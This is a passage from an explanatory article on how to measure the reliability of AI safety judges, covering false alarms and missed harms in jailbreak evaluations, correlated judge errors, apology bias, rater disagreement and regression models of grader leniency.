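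Both columns correctly describe the same judge. Psychologists call this effect of less varied items "range restriction". *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured its size for a different statistic, KR-20, which reflects how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. When Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent and varied only how much the simulated answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

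The filtered sample is still the right one for measuring how often a flag is correct. StrongREJECT had flagged all of the labelled responses, but only 22 percent were harmful. These false alarms can inflate success rates because evaluations often count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags any one of many responses to the same request. When the researchers corrected for this by multiplying the success rates by the judge's precision, several methods looked much weaker, and in one comparison the method with the highest reported success rate dropped to last place.

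However, this correction can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms without adding the harm that the judge missed. For single responses, the full correction is

true harm rate = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

If a judge flags 30 percent of responses with a precision of 50 percent, multiplying the two gives an estimated harm rate of 15 percent. But if the judge catches only 60 percent of harmful responses, the true rate is 25 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't be used to estimate this sensitivity, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

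An automated judge can miss more harmful responses than it wrongly flags. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts, including many that the evaluator had not flagged. The two agreed on 89.0 percent, which leaves 66 disagreements. The evaluator wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the failed attempts, or at most 14 responses. The other disagreements, at least 52, were successful jailbreaks that it missed. A study that labelled only flagged responses would have found none of these.

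In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, the automated grader's errors were also mostly missed breaches. A human annotator found 494 breaches among 618 responses. The grader flagged 402 and missed 31 percent of the breaches the annotator found. The sample was chosen to include many of the responses that were hardest for the grader, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary responses either.

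### How far to trust the human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 2,370 responses labelled by its researchers and 4,272 labelled by people hired through a labelling company. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

Label errors at that rate can't explain the judges' low accuracy. If 5 percent of all labels were wrong at random, about a fifth of the responses labelled harmful would be harmless, because harmless responses are much more common. A perfect judge would still match about 90 percent of the labels on the balanced set.

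The severity scores are less certain. The review checked only whether a score was below 3, so, as with *MHSafeEval*, it didn't test the choice between the higher levels. Noise in the human scores weakens any correlation with them, which may partly explain why the judges' scores didn't follow the human scale. The top of that scale also describes how fully a response complies with a request, not how much damage it could do. A judge that scored full instructions for a minor prank lower than partial instructions for a weapon would disagree with the scale for a sensible reason.

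### The concordance score

The researchers also asked whether agreement between the judges can replace human labels. They measured it with a concordance score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of votes is split. If a share p of the judges calls a response harmful, then

concordance = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With four judges there are only three possible values.

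| Vote | Concordance | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 33% |

One dissenting vote lowers the score by 0.81 on a panel of four judges but by only about 0.50 on a panel of nine, so scores from panels of different sizes aren't comparable.

Concordance, like percent agreement, does not correct for chance. If four judges each flag 95 percent of responses at random, their average concordance is 0.85, but their Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.

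Across 100 kinds of harmful request, the study found no clear relationship between the judges' average concordance and their accuracy. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The filter makes this more likely, because if StrongREJECT's flags for a request are mostly false alarms, judges that flag every response will agree perfectly and be wrong about most of the responses. The researchers still recommend the score for finding responses that divide the judges, which is reasonable because at least one judge must be wrong when they disagree.

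### Why shared errors make agreement weak evidence

The usual argument for a panel of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of responses and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8 percent, so a unanimous verdict is right 98.5 percent of the time. If the three always make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous, but only 80 percent are right. The judges agree more in the second case, but their agreement adds no information to a single judge's verdict.

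The jailbreak judges' errors are far from independent. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51 to 59 percent, but when the other three judges were all wrong about a response, each of these judges was right only 17 to 30 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, their accuracy would not have dropped.

However, a shared tendency to flag responses is enough to produce a drop like the study's, even if the judges don't misread the same particular responses. Four hypothetical judges that each flag 80 percent of a balanced set at random would be right half the time overall, but only 21 percent of the time when the other three are wrong. This is because nearly all the responses that the other three all get wrong are harmless, and the fourth judge usually flags those too. A shared tendency to flag is easier to fix than a shared blind spot, since each judge's cutoff can be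 raised, but the low AUROCs suggest that this wouldn't have helped much here.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine AI judges from seven model families. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those. With independent errors, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong.

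The judgments above weren't about safety, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found even stronger dependence between judges on safety data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human safety preferences. The judges come from three companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the human preference on 68 percent of the pairs, compared with 71 percent for the average single judge.

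Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models raised the effective number to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote to 71 percent. By this measure, the larger panel had more than twice as much independent evidence, but it was only three percentage points more accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Mistakes in the reference labels can also produce a high error correlation, even when the judges are right. Good judges will all disagree with the wrong labels, and the formula will count this as shared error. Three perfect judges would have an error correlation of 1 if they were scored against a flawed reference. This problem matters somewhat for safety preferences, where the right answer is often debatable, but less for the jailbreak study, where labelling errors seem too rare to account for the results.

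The formula uses the correlation between errors, not between verdicts, so an evaluator without reference labels can't apply it.

### Apologies and other surface features

Judges can share mistakes by responding to the same surface feature. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 AI judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content. In one test, the two responses in a pair were identical except that one apologized for being unable to answer before answering anyway, so the right verdict was a tie.

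Nine of the 11 judges preferred the version with the apology. The margin between its wins and its losses ranged from 39 percentage points for Mistral Large to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different models, adding an apology to one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the responses shifted it by up to 29.

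A judge's agreement with human labels didn't indicate how strongly it favoured apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest human agreement, at 71 percent, but favoured apologies by 66 points. Command R Plus was least affected by the apologies and tied for the lowest human agreement, at 62 percent.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that a judge can agree with people for the wrong reason if it relies on a feature that is common in safe responses. Suppose a validation set has 50 safe responses, 40 of which contain an apology, and 50 unsafe responses, none of which do. A judge that labels a response safe only when it contains an apology is right on 90 of the 100, and its kappa with the human labels is 0.80. If the next model apologises equally often in safe and unsafe responses, the same judge's kappa is 0. Several judges that used this rule would still agree with each other perfectly.

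A panel helps if its members have opposite biases. The most robust panel in the study combined Command R Plus with two judges that favoured different positions in the pair. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it.

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle apologies better. But *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a RAND project that tested four judges on four benchmarks, found that changes in formatting, wording or length could still cause failures, and that no judge was reliable on all of the tests.

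### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Evaluators sometimes run the same judge twice and report how often its verdicts match. Many set the judge's temperature (how randomly it chooses words) to zero and assume that repeated runs will then always give the same verdicts.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested this assumption on an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Some borderline responses passed in about half of 20 identical runs and failed in the rest. With the temperature set to zero, verdicts changed less often, but one or two of the seven borderline responses still got different verdicts across runs, even when the judge had to choose the most likely word every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as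 judges can't set it to zero.

Seven responses chosen for being borderline can't show how often verdicts change in a normal evaluation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured this on their full dataset with the temperature at zero. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts between runs, and Mistral 8x7B changed none. Yet Mistral agreed with people on 65 percent of verdicts, slightly less than GPT-4 Turbo's 67 percent. The kappa between Mistral's two runs would be 1, although about a third of its verdicts differed from the human ones.

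Repeated runs are useful for finding doubtful verdicts. The grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* judged each response five times. When its verdicts were split, its final label agreed with the human annotator's about as often as expected by chance (kappa = 0.01). An evaluator could send these responses to a person, but this wouldn't catch a consistent bias, such as a preference for apologies.

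### When the responses change

An agreement figure is an average over the validation set, so it depends on the mix of responses in that set. The hypothetical judge that passes every refusal and guesses on everything else is 97.5 percent accurate when 95 percent of the responses are refusals, 90 percent accurate when 80 percent are, and 60 percent accurate when 20 percent are. A stronger jailbreak method that leads to fewer refusals would therefore make the judge less accurate when there are more harmful responses to detect.

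A judge's accuracy can also change within one kind of response, so an evaluator who measures accuracy separately for refusals and other responses may still get the wrong average when recalculating it for a new mix. The HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to direct requests varied by as much as 13 points between Llama and Gemma, even though the balanced set had the same share of harmful responses for both. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could shift a safety judge's error rate by up to 0.24.

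The jailbreak researchers kept the 41 kinds of request on which the judges were most accurate and published them as a more reliable benchmark. The judges' average accuracy rose to 70 percent, from 53 or 57 percent (the paper gives both figures). Some of that rise is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to select the requests and to measure the improvement. An evaluation limited to these requests also can't detect a model that is dangerous only on the other 59 kinds.

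## What agreement means when human raters disagree about the right label

In the jailbreak study, reviewers rarely disputed the hired labellers' harmful-or-harmless labels, but on many other safety questions careful raters keep giving different answers. Evaluators usually reduce those answers to one reference label by majority vote, by averaging the scores or by asking the raters to reach a consensus, as Reese and colleagues did for replies about psychosis. Any kappa or correlation with that label also depends on which method the evaluators used.

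### One answer or every defensible answer

Suppose raters must say whether the message "I'll be waiting for you after work" is a threat. Without knowing who sent it, a rater could defend either answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that the instructions and the item don't determine a single correct rating. They argue that it can arise in judgments about toxic or demeaning language, physical safety threats and factual accuracy.

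The framework separates three choices an evaluator makes when comparing a judge with human raters. The first is what to ask the raters. Most evaluations use forced choice, in which a rater picks exactly one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every defensible answer.

The evaluator must then combine the raters' answers and pick a measure that compares the result with the judge's answer. Suppose ten raters see the message. With forced choice, three say "yes" and seven say "no". With response sets, two mark only "yes", four mark only "no" and four mark both.

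| Question | How the answers are combined | Result | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Majority label | No | Percent agreement, kappa, alpha |
| Forced choice | Share choosing each answer | Yes 0.3, no 0.7 | Distances between distributions |
| Response set | Answers that at least half accept | Yes and no | Coverage |
| Response set | Share accepting each answer | Yes 0.6, no 0.8 | Mean squared error |

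Coverage checks whether the judge's answer is among the accepted ones. For the last row, the evaluator runs the AI judge several times and calculates how often the judge accepts each answer. If the judge accepts "yes" in 20 percent of runs and "no" in all of them, the squared error for this message is (0.2 − 0.6)² + (1.0 − 0.8)² = 0.20.

### A perfect match with the majority and the wrong decisions

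The choice matters when someone acts on the ratings. Suppose a company wants to block any message that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called a threat. Of 100 messages, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clear threats and 30 are like the one above. The company should block 40 messages, but it would block only 10 if it relied on the majority label.

One AI judge always gives the majority label. Another flags all 40 messages that the company wants to block, plus 5 harmless ones.

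| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Wrong blocking decisions | 30% | 5% |
| Share flagged (target: 40%) | 10% | 45% |

An evaluator who picks the judge with the higher kappa gets six times as many wrong decisions.

The company could avoid this problem without response sets by blocking every message that at least 30 percent of raters call a threat. But forced choices can't distinguish between two cases in which three of ten raters answer "yes". In the first, three raters are sure that the message is a threat and seven are sure that it isn't. In the second, all ten think both answers are defensible, and three happen to pick "yes". With response sets, 30 percent of raters would include "yes" in the first case, and all of them would in the second.

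### Eleven tasks and nine judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Most of the tasks concern text quality, such as relevance, fluency and factual consistency, though the rated properties also include toxicity. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge that scored best, then checked how well it matched people's blocking decisions and how well it estimated how common a property is.

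Judges picked using the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31 percent worse than judges picked using response sets. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one measure of the distance between distributions, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. The standard approach did work on one task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the judge picked using kappa gave the most accurate estimate.

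The experiments have an important limitation. The existing datasets contained people's forced choices but not their response sets, so the researchers had to simulate the latter. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that a rater who picks the negative answer would also accept the positive one. With two possible answers, the share of raters who accept the positive answer is

accepted share = f + β × (1 − f)

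where f is the share who pick it under forced choice. In the threat example, f is 0.3 and β is 3/7, so the accepted share is 0.6. The researchers measured β for the AI judges, which answered in both formats, and assumed that people's values fall in the same range. On fluency, the judges' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53.

The 31 percent is therefore a worst case that depends on assumed human behaviour. The simulations also use the same β for every item in a task, so they leave out the contrast between the two three-to-seven splits, where an evaluator would learn the most from response sets.

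The paper first recommends removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. Where that isn't possible, it recommends collecting response sets and comparing them by mean squared error. If forced-choice data already exists, raters could answer a small subset of items in both formats. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete information about how people's forced choices relate to their response sets. If only forced choices are available, the paper recommends comparing the full distributions of answers instead of the majority labels. Response sets require more thought from raters, and the method works for a 1-to-5 harm scale but not for continuous scores.

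### Agreement on the items where people agree

Even with forced-choice labels, evaluators can learn more by separating the items people agree on from those they don't. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for several datasets with multiple human labels per item. In one of them, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet.

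| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha, judge and human majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge gives the wrong answer on 11 percent of the items that all five people found clear, even though it looks as good as a person in the first row. In a safety evaluation, these would be the most worrying errors, because the items weren't ambiguous.

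Alpha between people is 1.00 in the second row because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement. No judge could be expected to match that, so the comparison between the two alpha columns is less informative than it looks. A fairer test is to hold out one person and compare how often that person and Claude agree with the other four when those four agree with each other. On average, a given four of the five people agree on about 63 percent of the items, which is the 58 percent with no dissenter plus a fifth of the 25 percent with one. The fifth person agrees with them on 58/63, or 92 percent, of these items, and Claude on about 88 percent. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figures are about 91 percent for the fifth person and 80 percent for Claude. The judge is therefore worse than a person by 4 and 11 percentage points on the two datasets, compared with 11 and 20 on the unanimous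 items alone.

The two alphas in the first row aren't directly comparable either. The first measures agreement between individual people, and the second measures agreement between the judge and a majority, which contains less random error. Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, with independent errors. Two raters have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, but a sixth rater of the same ability has a kappa of 0.53 with the majority of the other five. An AI judge that scores 0.53 against that majority is therefore no better than one of the raters.

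In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by AI models, two experts rated the same 60 responses. Their kappa on a dimension called "Endorse" was only 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The two AI judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average across the study's three dimensions. The paper warns that such a result doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts.

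Disputed items can make even a judge that guesses seem to agree well with people. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations, in which a random labeller appeared to agree with people better than they agreed with each other when enough of the labels were disputed.

A judge that agrees more with the human majority also doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. In 38 comparisons between answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 53 percent. As judges, GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 74 percent and Claude preferred GPT-4's in 45 percent. Claude's estimate was closer to the human figure, although its alpha with the human majority was lower (0.20 against 0.27). With so few comparisons, the difference in alpha may be due to chance, but the threat example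 shows the same pattern.

### Comparing distributions of scores

A score for agreement with a reference label can hide how a judge uses a scale. Three experts rated the coherence of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, and the AI judge Mistral Large had an ordinal alpha of 0.49 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with their median ratings. Elangovan and colleagues grouped the summaries by the experts' median and plotted all the human and AI ratings in each group. The chart shows that Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24 percent of the summaries. A judge that used a harm scale this way would almost never give the most severe rating.

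The method of combining a judge's repeated ratings can also change the judge's correlation with human scores. On summaries whose relevance all three experts rated identically, Claude's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.49 when the researchers used the median of its ratings and 0.60 when they used the mean. The human scores were the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how the researchers combined Claude's ratings.

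To avoid relying on one correct score per item, the paper proposes a measure called binned Jensen-Shannon divergence. It sorts the items into bins by the median human score, then compares the distribution of human ratings (P) with that of the judge's ratings (M) in each bin:

JS(P, M) = ½ Σ P × log₂(P / Q) + ½ Σ M × log₂(M / Q)

Q is the average of P and M, and each sum runs over the levels of the scale. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no level in common. The overall figure is the average across bins, weighted by the number of items in each.

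With this weighting, the many harmless responses again hide disagreement on the others. For the coin-tossing judge in the constructed example, the harmless bin contains 180 responses and has a divergence of 0. The mild and severe bins contain 10 responses each. In both, the human always gives one level and the judge splits evenly between two, so the divergence is 0.31. The weighted average is only 0.03, which looks nearly perfect. The separate values for each bin would show the fault, as would the paper's charts.

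Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss serious errors on individual items. If every human rater gives an item a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, the other items in the bin may mask the error. They propose the measure as a supplement to existing coefficients, and also propose reporting results separately for items on which people agree.

### What annotators add to fixed categories

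These methods use the labels that raters give, but the available labels may not capture everything the raters think. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. They rated harm on a five-point scale and chose from fixed categories such as bias, violence and sexual content. They also wrote 5,372 optional comments.

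Many comments raised issues that the categories didn't cover. Annotators mentioned fear 233 times, most often for violent images and next most often for images rated as not harmful. Some annotators distinguished a racist prompt from the harmless image it produced. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, although developers would usually record it as a fault in image quality. Nudity sometimes distracted annotators from stereotypes or violence in the same image. Two annotators could therefore give the same harm score for different reasons, or different scores because they were judging different things.

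The comments may not represent all the annotators. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each and supplied at least 35 percent of the total. The study also used GPT-4o to detect moral reasoning in the comments, but in a test on labelled Reddit posts, GPT-4o found only 19 to 42 percent of the examples of each kind of moral reasoning. The study's finding that comments about care and purity go with slightly lower agreement is therefore tentative.

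The gaps between groups of annotators depended on whose harm they were asked to rate. Annotators rated each image's harm to themselves and to others on a scale from 0 to 4. For harm to themselves, women's average was 0.98 and men's was 0.77, a gap of 0.21. For harm to others, the averages were 1.21 and 1.13, a gap of 0.08. The gap between Black and White annotators was 0.39 for harm to themselves and 0.19 for harm to others. An evaluation that asks only "How harmful is this?" leaves each rater to decide whose harm to consider, which may cause some of the disagreement.

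Wang and colleagues say that annotators rated harm to themselves more consistently than harm to others, but the agreement scores suggest the opposite, since agreement was lower for harm to self (0.57) than for harm to others (0.66).

A more precise question wouldn't remove every difference. For one image whose prompt contained a racial slur, all the Black annotators chose "safe" and all the others chose "unsafe", so the majority label depends on who is in the pool. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small pools of raters with different backgrounds and found that South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 cases of bias that other raters would mark as safe.

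### Error to reduce or a difference to keep

Many evaluators treat disagreement between raters as error, so they write clearer instructions, train the raters and ask an adjudicator to settle the remaining cases. This is practical because a company needs one policy on what to block, and nobody can measure a judge's error rate without deciding which answers count as errors. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness or ignorance, and treating it as a valid perspective would keep bad labels in the data.

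There is evidence that better instructions help raters agree. Raters agreed fairly well in the psychosis study, which asked narrow questions, and in the suicide-risk study, which used a detailed rubric. But the psychosis study left out severity, and shared "Not Relevant" ratings may have raised agreement in the suicide-risk study.

Other researchers think some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about harm, which a single label erases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. They had similar training and a calibrated rubric, yet their intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and the paper suggests they differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. Each had a coherent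 clinical philosophy, and these philosophies led them to rate the same response differently.

This is strong evidence against the idea that expertise and a shared rubric are always enough to produce agreement. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because an intraclass correlation also drops when the responses are similar in quality, and with only three psychiatrists, a school of thought is hard to distinguish from one person's habits. An adjudicator could give every response a single label, but that label would partly reflect the adjudicator's own philosophy, a problem that also applies to *DisaBench*'s disputed labels.

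For severity scores, the two views lead to different references. If disagreement is error, every response has a true severity, averaging more raters gives a closer estimate of it, and the AI judge should match that average. If the disagreement is real, the average may describe nobody's view. Suppose all raters give ten responses a 3 on a 1-to-5 harm scale, and split evenly between 1 and 5 on another ten. The average is 3 for all 20, so a judge that always gives a 3 matches it perfectly. If an average of 4 or more counts as severe, none of the responses are severe, although a quarter of the individual ratings are 5s. On the second view, the judge should reproduce the split, or the evaluator should state whose ratings the judge is meant to match.

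On this view, correcting for strict and lenient raters may not be enough. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measured how closely different groups' scores follow severity, using expert raters' labels as the reference. Latinx raters were the least responsive to the severity of sexual content, but they and Black raters were the most responsive to the severity of bias. Gender made no significant difference. But low responsiveness can mean either that a group's ratings are noisy or that the group ranks the harms differently from the experts, which brings back the original dispute over whether disagreement is noise or a real difference in judgment.

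Response sets could help distinguish the two on individual items. If one rater accepts a severity of 2 or 3 and another accepts 3 or 4, they may give different scores under forced choice even though both accept a 3. If one accepts only 1 or 2 and the other only 4 or 5, no score satisfies both, and an AI judge that gives a 3 will be close to their average even though both raters reject that score.

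## Separating a grader's leniency from random disagreement

Judges can disagree because they view harm differently, but also because one is consistently more lenient. An evaluator can subtract a consistent difference but not an unpredictable one, and agreement coefficients combine the two in one number. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a regression model that separates them and demonstrates it on simulated scores.

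### A hidden score divided by cutpoints

The model is an ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing. In this model, each score comes from a hidden, continuous impression, such as how harmful a response seems. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into levels. If the levels are harmless, mild and severe, an impression below the lower cutpoint is scored "harmless", one between the cutpoints "mild", and one above the upper cutpoint "severe".

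The impression is the sum of a predictable part, φ, and random noise. The formulas are

ln( P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j) ) = c(j) − φ

φ = baseline + judge + tested model + item + judge × item

Here c(j) is the cutpoint just above level j. The baseline is the average over all judges, models and items. The judge term is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. The tested-model term is higher for models that give more harmful responses, and the item term is higher for prompts that draw more harmful responses from every model. The last term shows whether a judge scores the responses to one prompt higher or lower than the other terms predict.

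The table gives the chance of each level for two invented responses, with cutpoints at 2.2 and 3.0. The strict judge has a judge term of +1.

| Response | Judge | Harmless | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (φ = 0) | Average | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary (φ = 0) | Strict | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Dangerous (φ = 3) | Average | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Dangerous (φ = 3) | Strict | 14% | 13% | 73% |

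A steady shift on the hidden scale can therefore move some responses by more levels than others, depending on how close each response is to a cutpoint.

### An alpha below zero

In the main example, two AI models each answer four questions 25 times, and human and AI judges score the quality of every answer from 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests the judges agree less than they would by chance.

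In the fitted model, the human judges score consistently higher than the AI judges, while the judge-by-question terms are close to zero. Dubois and colleagues then subtract each judge's effect, simulate new scores from the model and recalculate alpha. The new alpha is much higher, so most of the disagreement came from some judges giving higher scores overall than others.

Judges can have the same low alpha whether or not adjusting for leniency would reconcile them. The earlier pair of judges, who always differ by two levels, have an interval alpha of −0.20, and removing that difference raises it to 1. Two judges who both use levels 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and whose scores have a correlation of −0.2, also have an interval alpha of −0.20. Their averages are the same, so subtracting each judge's average from their scores leaves alpha unchanged.

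The model also gives an uncertainty interval for alpha. A Bayesian regression produces many plausible sets of values for its terms instead of one best estimate. Evaluators can simulate scores from each set and calculate alpha each time, which gives a range of alphas. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a post introducing the framework, says this approach helps when data are noisy or limited. Evaluators can also get an interval without a regression by resampling the responses, but that doesn't show what alpha would be without the differences in level.

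The example does not test whether judges disagree about individual answers. Each question has 50 answers, but the model has no term for them individually. Two judges could disagree about which of the 50 are good and still give the question the same average score. In a safety evaluation, these disagreements may matter most.

A judge has to score the same response more than once before we can separate its consistent opinion of that response from random variation. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of AI essay graders, had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's, although the judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Based on the published variances, the differences between judges' scores break down as follows.

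| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| A judge's steady level | 42% |
| A level that changes with the essay topic | 3% |
| A judge's consistent opinion of a particular essay | 36% |
| Variation between runs of the same judge | 19% |

Subtracting each judge's average would remove the 42 percent, and averaging many runs would remove most of the 19 percent. Neither would remove the 36 percent, which is systematic but isn't leniency.

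### Judges that favour their own model family

To test whether a judge favours models from its own developer, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of judge and tested model. In their simulation, the AI judge from family A scores family A's model higher than the judge from family B does. They call this only possible self-bias because some of the intervals overlap.

A judge's favouritism is how much more it prefers its own family's model than the other judges do. Suppose human judges place model A 0.4 below model B on the hidden harm scale, and an AI judge from family A places it 1.0 below. The favouritism is the difference between these two gaps, 0.6. The evaluator needs an interval for that difference, because separate intervals for the two gaps can overlap even when the gaps clearly differ.

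### Harm ratings of eight models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), researchers at the data-labelling company Appen, used this kind of regression on real safety scores in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They collected 82,256 human ratings, on a harm scale from 1 to 5, of responses to 726 attack prompts. The responses came from four models and their four successors. The regression had terms for the rater, the prompt and the tested model.

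In a related regression on whether each attack succeeded, the variance was 0.36 between raters and 2.32 between prompts. These estimates are approximate because the fitting procedure didn't fully converge. The rater variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.60 on the hidden scale. If an average rater has a 25 percent chance of calling a response harmful, a rater one standard deviation stricter has a 38 percent chance, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient has a 15 percent chance.

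Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, which makes comparisons between generations less certain. The standard error for GPT-5 against GPT-4o is 0.24, compared with 0.06 for two models of the same generation. Two separate panels with a rater standard deviation of 0.60 would produce an error of about 0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23. The interval is wider because the regression can't separate the newer model's harmfulness from the newer panel's strictness.

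*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested the four newer models in English and Mexican Spanish, with nine people rating the responses in each language. For English, the researchers chose nine of 12 available raters to match the Spanish panel's demographics. The prompts, models and number of available raters match the earlier study, so these are probably the same English ratings with three people left out. If so, we can work out roughly how often those three called a response harmful.

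| Model | All 12 raters | The nine kept | The three left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 11% | about 43% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 18% | about 53% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | about 69% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 31% | about 43% |

The choice of raters affects the papers' conclusions. The earlier paper reports that attacks succeeded more often on the newer Claude and GPT models than on the older ones. The later paper reports almost no change for Claude and a decrease for GPT, although its GPT-5 figure also averages in the Spanish results. The papers may count successes slightly differently, since their rates for the older Claude model differ by about two percentage points, but their rates for the newer Claude model differ by much more.

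A single rater term wouldn't fully describe the three omitted raters either, because their odds of calling a response harmful were about six times those of the other nine raters for Claude but less than twice those for Qwen.

Steady leniency can't explain the later paper's most interesting result. In English, attacks succeeded more often against Pixtral (46 to 55 percent, depending on whether the prompt included an image) than against Qwen (31 to 32 percent). In Spanish the order reversed, with 35 to 36 percent for Qwen and 31 to 33 percent for Pixtral. A panel that is lenient towards everything would lower both models' rates but not reverse their order. However, nobody rated both languages, so the Spanish panel could still have been lenient towards something particular to Pixtral's responses.

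The overall alpha is 0.533, which Ford and colleagues attribute to skewed scores rather than real disagreement. Steady differences between the raters would also lower alpha. The regression estimates those differences, so the researchers could remove them and recalculate alpha, as Dubois and colleagues do, to see whether they did.

### Leniency only on severe cases

A single judge term assumes that a judge is equally lenient along the whole hidden scale. Suppose that a human scores 200 responses as 180 harmless, 10 mild and 10 severe, while an AI judge scores them as 180 harmless, 16 mild and 4 severe. A single judge term fitted to these totals is only about 0.03, even though the AI judge calls responses severe less than half as often as the human does. The term is small because the two judges use "harmless" equally often and most of their scores are "harmless".

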